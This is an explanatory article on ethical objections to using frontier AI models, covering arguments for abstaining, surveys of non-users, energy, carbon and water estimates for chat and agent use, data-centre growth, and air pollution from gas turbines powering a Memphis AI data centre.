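# Ethical objections to using frontier AI models: environment, labour, wealth and military use

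## What is the objection to using frontier AI models, and who makes it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A person types or speaks a request, and the model replies with text, computer code or images. The best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Microsoft builds a similar assistant, Copilot, into its office software, and Elon Musk's AI company runs one called Grok. Developers usually run these models on servers they own or rent. They sell access by subscription or by the amount of computing a customer uses, and often offer a limited version for free.

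To train a model, the developer passes a huge body of material through it, much of it text from the public internet and scanned books, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts that material well. Further rounds of training shape how it answers. Training costs a great deal and happens once for each model. Inference is the computing done each time someone uses the finished model. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, for example reading a folder of code, changing it, running tests and trying again when they fail. Every step needs more inference, so an agent uses far more computing than a single chat reply. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone download and run the model. Such models are called open-weight. A model that someone runs on their own hardware is called local, and no company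 sees the requests.

Many people refuse to use frontier models, or limit their use, because they think that the companies behind them do serious harm and that users share in it. Set out as an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. The company behind the model does a serious wrong.
2. Using the model connects the user to that wrong.
3. The connection gives the user a reason not to use the model.
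4. Nothing outweighs that reason.

If all four premises hold, the user ought not to use the model. Premise 3 gives only a pro tanto reason against using it, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, so the argument also needs premise 4.

Hardly anyone who refuses to use these models writes the argument out like this. William Bowman, who runs a research lab at the University of British Columbia, comes close. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman (2026) complains that people argue over the ethics of these tools without making their own ethical assumptions explicit. Of the popular arguments, he rejects those from electricity, copyright and lost jobs, at least as reasons for an individual to abstain. He keeps what he calls the power argument, that the AI industry gathers power at other people's expense and uses it to do harm. He therefore accepts premise 1 but doubts premise 2, because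 he thinks the industry is funded by investors and debt, so neither a request nor a subscription makes it stronger. He admits this is debatable.

The argument for premise 4 depends on the ethics behind it. Bowman holds that no amount of pleasure makes up for a harm when a harmless choice is available, so he needs almost no further argument for the premise. By contrast, in *LLMs are not neutral tools, using them harms people today*, the programmer who writes the blog Coffee on the Keyboard weighs the damage from energy use and badly paid data work against a productivity gain that is "marginal at best", and decides that the gain is not worth it. That position is weaker than Bowman's in one respect, since somebody who gains a great deal from the tools could accept everything else in the post and still use them.

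### Four links and two kinds of argument

Premise 2 speaks of a connection, and there are four ways a user might have one.

- Resources: a request makes a data centre draw a little more electricity.
- Money: a subscription adds to the revenue that pays for the company's next project.
- Data: a company may train its next model on the conversations that users have with this one.
- Approval: a colleague who sees the tool in daily use concludes that it must be acceptable.

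Using an AI model can consume resources, give its developer data and bring in money, but not every use does all three. A free account involves no payment, though it still consumes resources and may supply data. A model run locally uses the user's own electricity but sends the developer neither money nor conversations.

Refusers disagree about how far using a model signals approval of it. A computer scientist blogging at ionathan.ch adopted the argument about power in Bowman's essay but drew a stricter conclusion. *Why I don't use generative AI* argues that companies can only tell whether they have pushed their products successfully by counting use, so they take every request as a sign that people want the product. Use alone then gives the industry power, whoever pays. Bowman has since added a note to his essay calling a version of this point, about usage statistics that keep investment flowing,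 "pretty compelling". The blogger also worries that academics who talk about using the tools make them seem useful to their peers, and that a careful user cannot ensure that people who follow the example will be careful too.

Cutting across the four links is a distinction between two kinds of argument. A difference-making argument holds that use is wrong because it makes some harm larger or more likely: someone who sends a thousand requests causes a power station to burn more gas. A participation argument holds that use is wrong because it takes part in a wrong or benefits from it, even if it changes nothing: a novelist who drafts with a model that a company trained on pirated books profits from the piracy, although the copying ended long ago. (Philosophers discuss the second kind mostly under the name of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits.)

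Coffee on the Keyboard makes a difference-making argument throughout. The post sets aside "big picture" worries about concentrated power and focuses on particular people whom the tools hurt now. By contrast, Carmen Mitchell and Torie Quiñonez, two librarians at California State University San Marcos, argue in *The Roots of this Tree are Rotten!*, a zine for students, that no ethical use is possible, because companies built the tools from stolen work before any student opened them. They cite a count of 54 lawsuits against AI companies in October 2025. The count shows how many rights holders feel wronged but does not establish that they are right. If they are, a user cannot undo the wrong by using the tool sparingly, which makes this a participation argument.

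The distinction between difference-making and participation arguments matters because evidence that one person's requests have no effect would refute the first but not the second.

### Two other objections

People often run this objection together with the complaint that AI output is poor. The campaign page whynoai.info's *Why No AI?* lists "It's generic slop" alongside theft, pollution and the exploitation of workers. If a model never made mistakes, the complaint about slop would disappear, but those about theft and pollution would remain. Bowman makes the same point by asking whether the models would become ethical to use once they improved. He adds that anyone who wastes a reviewer's time by submitting a thoughtless paper is the one to blame. Andy Balaam separates the two complaints in *Why I Don’t Use AI*, an article for the programmers' association ACCU. He devotes the body of the piece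 to ethical reasons and puts the tools' failure to do what their owners promise under "other reasons".

One borderline case is that relying on a model might dull the user's own skills. Bowman came to think that harm to oneself counts ethically, but this is still not a wrong by the company to a third party unless the company knowingly encourages it.

These objections are also separate from the fear that AI may cause a catastrophe, for instance if future systems escape human control or help someone build a weapon. That fear depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. A person who thinks the forecast absurd can still hold every objection here, because these objections concern what companies have already done or are doing now. The two concerns can also lead to different choices. Somebody who fears catastrophe may happily pay the developer that seems most cautious, while somebody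 who objects to that developer's data centres or training data will see no reason to.

### From total refusal to changing supplier

People who accept much the same premises reach quite different conclusions. Total refusal to use AI has become known as "AI veganism", by analogy with people who choose to avoid meat rather than those who have yet to try it. Making Science Public (2026), a blog on science and language, traces the prominent use of the phrase to a July 2025 article by David Joyner, an expert on online education, and lists milder alternatives such as "AI hesitancy", which echoes "vaccine hesitancy". Theories of how technologies spread assume that hesitant people eventually adopt them, but Joyner's article, which Georgia Tech's *‘AI Veganism’* reprints, suggests that AI may not follow that course.

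In *Generative AI vegetarianism* (sboots.ca, March 2026), Sean Boots, who helps people use AI tools on government data in his day job, describes avoiding generative tools as far as he can. He does not use ChatGPT or its rivals, "full stop". He switches off Copilot, Gemini and Apple's assistant wherever the settings allow, ignores the AI features he cannot switch off, does not share AI-made pictures or articles, and picks software without such features. He keeps spellcheck, spam filters, recommended playlists and the face recognition that sorts his family photos. The comparison with vegetarianism fits mostly because he does not condemn friends who use the tools, and he saves his strong opinions for institutions that buy them. He lists reasons ranging from lost creative work to electricity, and says that one or two are enough.

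Others refuse AI only for certain activities. The web developer behind hidde.blog's *Note on "AI"* avoids writing with generative AI, citing copied work, bias and the companies' politics. Some of the professional visual artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) gave up the tools after learning how companies had obtained the training images, and some treat text models differently from image models. Several used AI because an employer or client pressed them to, and a 3D artist who does not use image generators still had to work from AI pictures that clients supplied.

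Bowman's own practice is roughly to refuse only to pay. He has spent ten dollars on experiments, uses some commercial models through free university access, and regards the cost to the companies as a small bonus. He has no qualms about local models. This makes sense if the harm lies in giving the companies money. On the ionathan.ch view, the harm comes from adding to the usage count, so using a free account is no better.

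Switching provider makes sense only for someone who thinks one company's conduct is markedly worse than another's. Even some people who refuse all the models hint at this distinction. Coffee on the Keyboard rejects Claude, Cursor, GPT, Gemini and Copilot, then adds "Absolutely not Grok." Organised efforts include the QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT and the boycott that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for.

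### How common is it?

Who appears to object depends heavily on what researchers ask. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 51% said they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Of these, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% gave worries about their personal information. But Pew offered only five possible reasons, and none concerned the environment, workers or the companies' conduct, so the survey cannot show how many people abstain on those grounds.

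Scientists give a better view because they answered in their own words. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers 868 researchers who write code, nearly all at American universities, and sorts 210 written answers by theme. Ethical concerns appeared in 45 of the answers (21.4%), as often as the wish to remain a self-reliant programmer and slightly more often than having no need for the tools. The survey put the question only to people who had never tried AI coding tools or had stopped using them, so the answers leave out any ethical concerns among current users. The 45 are about 5% of the whole sample, which the researchers recruited through mailing lists and newsletters and do not present as representative.

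The ethics category is also broader than the objection in premise form. It includes 25 answers that express environmental worries and 24 that complain about companies and their practices, but also 13 that express general mistrust. O'Brien and colleagues' example of general mistrust is that machine learning "has serious limitations", which is a complaint about output. Since an answer could carry several labels, between 25 and 45 answers make the objection itself.

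Employees look more opposed. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup study of 23,717 US workers. Among those whose employer makes AI available but who do not use it, 43% say they are ethically opposed to using it. Their reason could as easily be that they think machine-written work is cheating as that they object to data centres.

The clearest warning about such numbers comes from *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026), a study for the chatbot developer Inflection AI. Kaye asked about 100 Americans who had not used a chatbot in the past week why not, then showed them 25 possible reasons. Barely 7% mentioned the environment unprompted, but 62% ticked it on the checklist, more than ticked any other reason. Kaye concludes that the environment is a respectable stand-in for a vaguer distrust of the industry. That may be so, but a checklist can also remind people of reasons they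 really hold, and the sample is tiny. When Verasight's *“I don't need it” is the top reason Americans skip AI* asked 517 non-users for their main reasons in summer 2025, 12% chose the environment, 27% chose the impact on society, and 53% said they had no need of AI.

Far more people disapprove of AI companies than refuse to use AI. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. But ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in InternetUA's *Користувачі дедалі критичніше ставляться до ШІ, але частіше ним користуються* (2026), a Ukrainian report on how use is rising while opinion worsens. Some people who object to AI still use it, and Kemp reports that a quarter of employees who use it infrequently say they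 are ethically opposed to it. The blogger at ionathan.ch uses no generative AI but admits to the same inconsistency about chocolate, coffee and cod.

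## How much energy, water and carbon does one person's use take?

Resource use is the only one of the four links between a user and an AI company's harms that researchers have managed to quantify. They measure electricity in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt light bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour, and 1,000 Wh make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. An average American home uses about 29 kWh a day. Published figures for one AI request range from less than 0.1 Wh to several hundred. Analysts at Watershed, which helps companies account for their emissions, point out in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) that such figures depend heavily on what the estimator chose to count.

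### From a question to a watt-hour

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The servers process the whole input in one pass, then produce the answer one token at a time. For an ordinary question, producing the answer takes most of the energy, so the answer's length is a sensible starting point for estimating energy use.

In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (early 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated the energy use of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models, so he guessed, deliberately on the high side, that producing each token uses about 100 billion parameters. Each parameter needs roughly two arithmetic operations, so a token takes about 200 billion operations and a generous answer of 500 tokens takes about 100 trillion.

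Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second, enough to finish the answer in a tenth of a second. But chips that serve chatbots spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Josh You assumes they reach a tenth of their top speed, so the answer takes one chip about a second. Counting its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 can draw 1,500 watts, and it typically draws about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. One second at that power comes to 0.29 Wh, which Josh You rounds to 0.3.

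The user waits longer than a second because the chip works on many people's requests at once, which is called batching. Batching greatly affects the energy used per request. In 2022, researchers ran BLOOM, a research model of comparable size, without batching and measured about 4 Wh per request.

Cooling and power conversion add to the electricity that the computers draw. Google puts this overhead at 9% across its data centres. Sustainable AI Group publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose little, and its *CLEER Dashboard* assumes 45% for an average American site.

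### What a chat message uses

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the energy used by the servers behind the Gemini app in May 2025 and divided it by the number of prompts, so they did not have to guess at chip speeds. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for machines kept idle in case of a surge, and 0.02 for building overhead. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gave 0.10 Wh, and many laboratory benchmarks measure about as narrowly.

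"Median" has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A one-line question and a long request to the same model therefore count the same. They preferred a median because a few very demanding prompts would pull up the mean. That is fair for describing a typical user, but the demanding prompts use electricity too, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total. The figure also leaves out training, the user's device and its internet connection.

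In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated the energy used per request. They used published speed tests of three large open-weight models and drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and building overhead. With a typical answer of 300 tokens, the median request used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of requests used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. With a typical answer of 5,000 tokens, as happens when a model writes out long reasoning before it replies, the median rose to 3.91 Wh. They assumed busy, well-run servers, so the estimates suit a large company's service but would be too low for a small one.

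Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in a June 2025 post, quoted in Willison (2025), but did not explain his method. His figure is close to the other estimates, but Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, wondered in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025) whether he had taken it from Epoch AI. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

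All of these estimates are about a tenth of the 3 Wh that people still quote. That figure comes from a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, which assumed less efficient chips running at full power and answers of 2,000 tokens. Josh You cites a collection of real chatbot conversations in which the average answer was about 260 tokens. Still, 3 Wh may have been reasonable for its time, because such figures go out of date quickly. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier.

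### The share of training

Models also use energy in training. Josh You estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or some 50 million kWh. ChatGPT's users were then sending a billion messages a day. Spread over a year of messages at that rate, the training energy adds about 0.13 Wh to each.

But the final training run follows a long series of experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that Epoch AI's researchers found the final run makes up less than a quarter of the research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If each answer is assigned a share of all that research, the share could easily exceed the energy used to produce the answer. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of development.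 At that rate, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

Whether to include training depends on the question. An average share divides the total energy, water and carbon, including training, among everyone who uses the model. The marginal effect is the difference that one more message makes, and You's analysis leaves training out of it because a model does not wear out with use. Heavy demand may still encourage a company to train the next model, but measuring electricity cannot settle whether it does.

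### Carbon and water

Researchers estimate a prompt's carbon emissions by multiplying its energy use by the emissions rate of the electricity supply, and the choice of rate makes a large difference. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which converts other greenhouse gases into the same unit) for Google's median prompt. They used a rate of 94 grams per kWh, which credits Google for clean power it has contracted to buy. The grids where its data centres are located emit an average of 345 grams per kWh. At that rate, with the same allowance for manufacturing the hardware, the prompt emits about 0.09 grams. Ritchie notes that the contracted clean power does not necessarily reach the data centres, although the contracts help to finance it.

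The American average is about 341 grams per kWh. Some new data centres generate their own electricity from gas, and Sustainable AI Group assumes this by default, at 640 grams. Even with the same energy estimate, a request's emissions can differ by a factor of nearly seven between reasonable assumptions about the electricity.

Data centres use water to cool their servers, and power stations use it to generate the electricity. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, covers only the water its data centres evaporate, at 1.15 litres for each kWh their computers use. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power generation consumes another 4.35 litres per kWh on average, though that figure rests on disputed assumptions. It would add about one millilitre per prompt.

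The French developer Mistral reported much higher figures for a 400-token answer, at 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water. Ritchie thinks these figures include training, though Mistral did not report training separately.

### The argument that chatbot use is trivial

The best-known case for ignoring these numbers is that of the writer Andy Masley. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, asks whether anyone should limit their use for the sake of the climate and answers with "a resounding and conclusive 'No.'" The post draws on Google's August 2025 study, and it assumes 0.3 Wh per prompt. To that Masley adds training, the making of the chips, idle machines, cooling, transmission, and electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than average. The total is 0.28 grams of CO2 per prompt, about one 150,000th of what an average American emits in a day. By his reckoning:

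- a prompt emits as much as driving a car four feet;
- being vegan for a year saves as much as skipping a million prompts;
- giving up one flight to Europe saves as much as skipping ten million.

He puts water use at about 2 millilitres per prompt, including the water used by power stations, compared with 1,600 litres a day for the average American's water footprint.

In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley also calculates that a person would have to send about 1,000 prompts to raise their daily emissions by 1%. Reading the replies would take six and a half hours, even if each were only 100 words long. He argues that someone who spent the day this way would probably emit less than usual, because they would not be driving or shopping.

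Ritchie's version is more cautious and holds for a wider range of estimates. In May 2025 she assumed 3 Wh per query, following Masley's earlier work, and found that even moderate use was a very small part of most people's footprint. By August she thought the true figure might be ten times lower, which left her conclusion unchanged. At that lower figure, a hundred queries a day use about 0.3% of an average Briton's electricity and 0.1% of an average American's. She makes an exception for people who generate a lot of video. One estimate is nearly 1 kWh per five-second clip, though she doubts it.

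This argument is very hard to fault when applied to someone who types questions and reads the answers. A critic would have to show that the energy figures are wrong by a factor of about a hundred, but the measured and estimated values differ by far less. Coffee on the Keyboard's objection from energy use therefore does not apply to one person's consumption from this kind of use.

Both writers were answering a question about chatbots, though. Masley's argument from time works because a person can only read so fast, but an agent can run without anyone reading along. It can run for an hour while its user drives to the shops, and several can run at once.

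### Why agents change the sum

An agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, turns one instruction into a string of requests. The software developer Simon Couch describes the process in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (January 2026). When he asks the agent to familiarise itself with a project, his computer sends that sentence along with almost 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions. The model replies with a command to list some files. His computer runs the command and sends back the result with everything that came before, and the model issues another command. This repeats, so his one sentence produces five or ten requests, each longer than the last.

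Reprocessing the whole history every time would be extremely wasteful, so developers store the results of the first pass in a cache and reuse them. In agent use, nearly all tokens come from this cache. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, examined ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code and found that 94.8% of almost a billion tokens were cached. In a company case study, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of the input was cached.

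A cached token costs less energy than a new one, but it still costs something. To produce each token of an answer, the chips have to fetch the stored results for all the earlier tokens from memory. A long history therefore makes every word of the reply more expensive. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much more, and the answer one assumes can decide the whole estimate. Vartziotis and colleagues give the details of one typical request from their records, with 153,355 cached tokens, 804 new ones and an output of only 389. Its energy depends on how the cached tokens count:

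| Treatment of cached tokens | Energy for the request |
|---|---|
| Ignored, along with all other input (EcoLogits, an online calculator to which Masley refers his readers) | 0.7 Wh |
| At a tenth of the rate for new input (Couch's rates) | about 7 Wh |
| By the memory traffic they cause (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 11.5 Wh |
| At the full rate for new input (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 30.1 Wh |

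Couch based his rates on Epoch AI's estimate that a request with 100,000 tokens of input takes about 40 Wh. He used Anthropic's prices to split this into 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, so he assumed they use a tenth of the energy. He calls the method "napkin math", and prices reflect business strategy as well as electricity. He estimated that his median session used 41 Wh and his median day, on which he runs two or three agents at once, used 1,300 Wh.

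In August 2026, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, got much larger numbers from his own records, which he describes in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per typed prompt. His median session used about 0.6 kWh and his average day 3.0 kWh, more than two refrigerators use in a day. On his heaviest day, when several agents worked through a large geographical analysis, he used 11 kWh.

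Hausfather's median session uses about fifteen times as much energy as Couch's, mainly because it processes far more tokens. It has over a hundred requests and around ten million tokens, compared with 24 requests and under 600,000 tokens for Couch's. Hausfather sets agents to analyse large sets of data, and they start further agents. The two mostly use the same method, and both count a cached token as a tenth of a new one. Energy use per million tokens is about 70 Wh for Couch's median session and 53 Wh over Hausfather's eight weeks. Their daily use differs less, at 3.0 kWh for Hausfather and 1.3 kWh for Couch, partly because Couch fits many small sessions into a day. Hausfather's daily figure is an average, which a few very heavy days push up, while Couch's is a median.

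The cache matters more to how reliable either figure is. Hausfather tried counting cached input at 1% to 25% of the energy of new input, and also tried two other published methods. His estimates for the eight weeks ranged from 70 to 330 kWh. Even that range may be too narrow. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated 248 kWh for a workload less than a third the size of his, while EcoLogits gives about 10 kWh for the same workload. Applied to Hausfather's tokens, their rate would give roughly 800 kWh and that of EcoLogits about 30. EcoLogits must be too low for agents because it cannot account for the energy used to process a long history. Vartziotis and colleagues, however, based their estimate of memory energy on tests of short requests to smaller models, and they place their own result at or towards the high end of what is plausible. Hausfather's central figure lies between the two, and little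 more can be said in its favour until Anthropic publishes measurements.

Anthropic's revenue provides a rough check on Couch's rates. He spends about $17.50 on a median day, which works out to about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the $10 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning would imply about 85 megawatts for inference. The check was suggested by You, who had estimated from the company's data centres that it must use more than 80 megawatts. The match is loose, but a tenfold error in Couch's rates would probably have shown up.

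Token counts also miss some of the energy. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, reports research from the South Korean university KAIST in which some agent requests used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot's, partly because chips stayed switched on while the agent waited for its tools. Users also can't easily predict how much a task will use. In the tests for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same programming task. The energy researcher David Mytton concludes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the useful measure is now energy per completed task, because what looks like one request to a user can take widely different amounts of energy.

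Ritchie has adjusted her own account in the same direction. Her 2026 summary, *How much electricity does AI consume?*, still puts a hundred chatbot questions at only about 30 Wh. But she calculates that a person who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each would use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of an average American's electricity use, which she calls "not nothing". Hausfather reports that Masley's June 2026 calculator puts a single agent session of 100,000 tokens at about 459 Wh, as much as 1,500 of the prompts in Masley's original argument.

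### A year of light use and a year of heavy use

The first case is an American who sends a free chatbot ten messages a day, at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh each. The second is an American who works with agents as much as Hausfather does. A third case, between these two, repeats Couch's median day over 220 working days. The first two use electricity from the average American grid, at 341 grams per kWh. The refrigerator figure of 1.3 kWh a day follows Couch's remark that his daily use is like running an extra refrigerator.

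| | Electricity | CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chat messages a day for a year | 2.2 kWh | 0.7 kg |
| A year of coding at Couch's rate | 290 kWh | 100 kg |
| A year of agents at Hausfather's rate | 1,100 kWh | 370 kg |
| A refrigerator for a year | 470 kWh | 160 kg |
| One five-mile drive in a petrol car | – | 2 kg |
| One return flight, San Francisco to New York, economy | – | about 740 kg |

The car emits 400 grams of CO2 a mile, the standard American figure for exhaust alone. Hausfather reports that the flight's emissions are twice his annual total, a figure that excludes the warming effect of vapour trails.

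A year of the chat user's messages emits less CO2 than a two-mile drive. Even a hundred messages a day, at the outdated estimate of 3 Wh each, would emit only 37 kg a year, about as much as driving 90 miles. No plausible correction to these figures would make chat use a significant part of anyone's footprint.

The heavy user's year is equivalent to about 930 miles of driving or half the flight. It is roughly 2% of Hausfather's figure of 18 tonnes for an average American, so it would not dominate that person's emissions either, but it is a new source, and about as large as the emissions people have in mind when they decide to skip a trip. The estimate is also far less certain, and Hausfather gives a range of 150 to 730 kg on the average grid. His central estimate would drop to about 100 kg if the electricity were as clean as Google reports its own to be, and rise to 700 kg if it came from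 gas turbines on site. These figures exclude any share of the emissions from training.

At 2 millilitres a message, the chat user uses about 7 litres of water a year. For the agent user, Google's cooling rate gives about 1,200 litres a year on site. The Berkeley figure adds some 4,800 litres at power stations, or about 2,200 if it is roughly halved, as Masley does to be conservative. The agent user's yearly total equals two to four days of the average American's water footprint. A litre matters more in a dry place, but Anthropic does not disclose where its servers run.

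Most people are much closer to the first of these users. Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of Americans who use AI rely on free chatbots, and Hausfather describes himself as a much heavier user than most. Heavy users can also use much less energy. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a new session, without the accumulated history, would have cut their engineer's energy use by up to 60%. They also estimate that Anthropic's largest model in their records needed about ten times as much energy as its smallest for the same tokens.

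Hausfather and Couch both kept using AI after measuring their own use. Hausfather now sends simple work to smaller models and thinks the source of the electricity matters much more than personal restraint. Couch says an extra refrigerator's worth of power "would make me think twice", but he continued at the same rate and began giving money to groups that promote clean energy.

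## What do AI data centres do to the climate and to the people near them?

Data centres are buildings full of servers, which run websites, bank records and video streams as well as AI. One chatbot user accounts for a tiny share of their electricity use, but the total is large and growing quickly. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), that was 17% more than in 2024, and data centres focused on AI used about 50% more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026) reports that world electricity consumption grew by 3%, to 28,600 TWh.

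| | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 140 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Other data centres | about 345 TWh | about 485 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Share of world electricity | 1.7% | about 3% |

Two of the agency's forecasts imply that AI-focused centres used a little under a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, and about 0.5% of the world's. The agency expects these centres to reach 465 TWh by 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides from the agency, forecasts that the other centres will grow by 40% between 2025 and 2030. The boundary between the two groups is rough, because "AI-focused" means only that a centre holds many of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. AI here also includes much more than chatbots.

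Even the 2025 total is an estimate, which the IEA bases mainly on the number of servers that manufacturers ship. The 2030 total also depends on how many chips the industry expects to make, how efficient they become and how many people want AI. But the agency's central forecast has hardly changed since its 2025 report, because equipment shortages limit how fast companies can build, however much they spend.

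AI is a modest but growing source of emissions. The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the emissions of the world's power stations. Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030 but almost half of the growth in the United States, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* page. In the regions where they cluster, they already use as much as 20 to 30% of the electricity.

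### How tiny requests and large totals fit together

Chat messages account for very little of the electricity data centres use. The IEA considers a hypothetical 10 billion text requests a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, and assumes a generous 1 Wh for each. That comes to 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Adding an unrequested AI answer to every web search would therefore not explain the growth in electricity use either.

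Most data centre electricity still goes to computing other than AI. Within AI, a few kinds of use take far more energy than a typed question. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day at 0.6 Wh a message, they would use 2.2 TWh a year. Two million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather would use the same amount. The IEA estimates that an agent's task takes around 50 Wh when the model reasons at length, counting only the AI chips. Making a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. Businesses also build models into customer support and office software, where a program may send the requests without a person waiting for the answer.

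Training a model like GPT-4o adds an estimated 50 million kWh. This is only 0.05 TWh, but companies also run many experiments for each model they release. The IEA thinks inference now uses more electricity than training. Nobody outside the companies can check this properly, because none of those that publish an electricity figure per request has published a breakdown of its total use.

So Masley can be right that a chat message uses a trivial amount of electricity, even while the industry's total use grows by half in a year. The IEA reports that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but greater efficiency encourages people to run more tasks and attempt bigger ones, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

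### Gas turbines and the air in Southaven

The best-documented local harm comes from a private gas power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. It supplies Colossus 2, a data centre just over the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) trains Grok. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the company brought in portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough power on its timetable. Mississippi decided that these turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

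Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, harms the lungs, and NOx also reacts in the air to form ozone and fine particles. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide around the turbines with readings from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. Between April and July 2026, the amount in the air within 5 km of the turbines rose, relative to the surrounding area, by about 49% of its earlier level. No rise at any of 655 other urban locations in the country was as unusual, in that year or any other since 2020. The rise near the turbines grew as the company added more of them, and it extended downwind. The two nearby public power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

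About 116,000 people live in the area where the rise was greatest. Three-quarters of them are Black, 27% live below the poverty line, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that has been active recently is 25 km away. A satellite measures the gas in the whole column of air above a place, so these readings show that pollution rose sharply but not whether the air at street level breaks a legal limit.

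Qiang and colleagues estimate, from the types of turbine on site and the hours they ran, that the plant emitted 216 kg of NOx an hour. Their modelling suggests that this would cause about 4.4 early deaths a year. Using a more recent study of how particles affect mortality would raise the estimate to 8.5. More than 80% of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi, because the NOx forms particles over several hours as the wind carries it away. The estimate leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

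In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of the plume to estimate emissions and got four times as much NOx, an average of 870 kg an hour after February. If they are right, the deaths would rise roughly in proportion. But even if all the turbines without modern filters ran at full power all the time, that figure implies that they emitted 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour. Exhaust tests on similar turbines elsewhere, which Qiang and colleagues cite, gave 0.36 and 0.38 kg. Gas deliveries to the site also fit the lower estimate. Unless these turbines are much dirtier than others of their type, actual emissions are probably nearer 216 kg an hour than 870.

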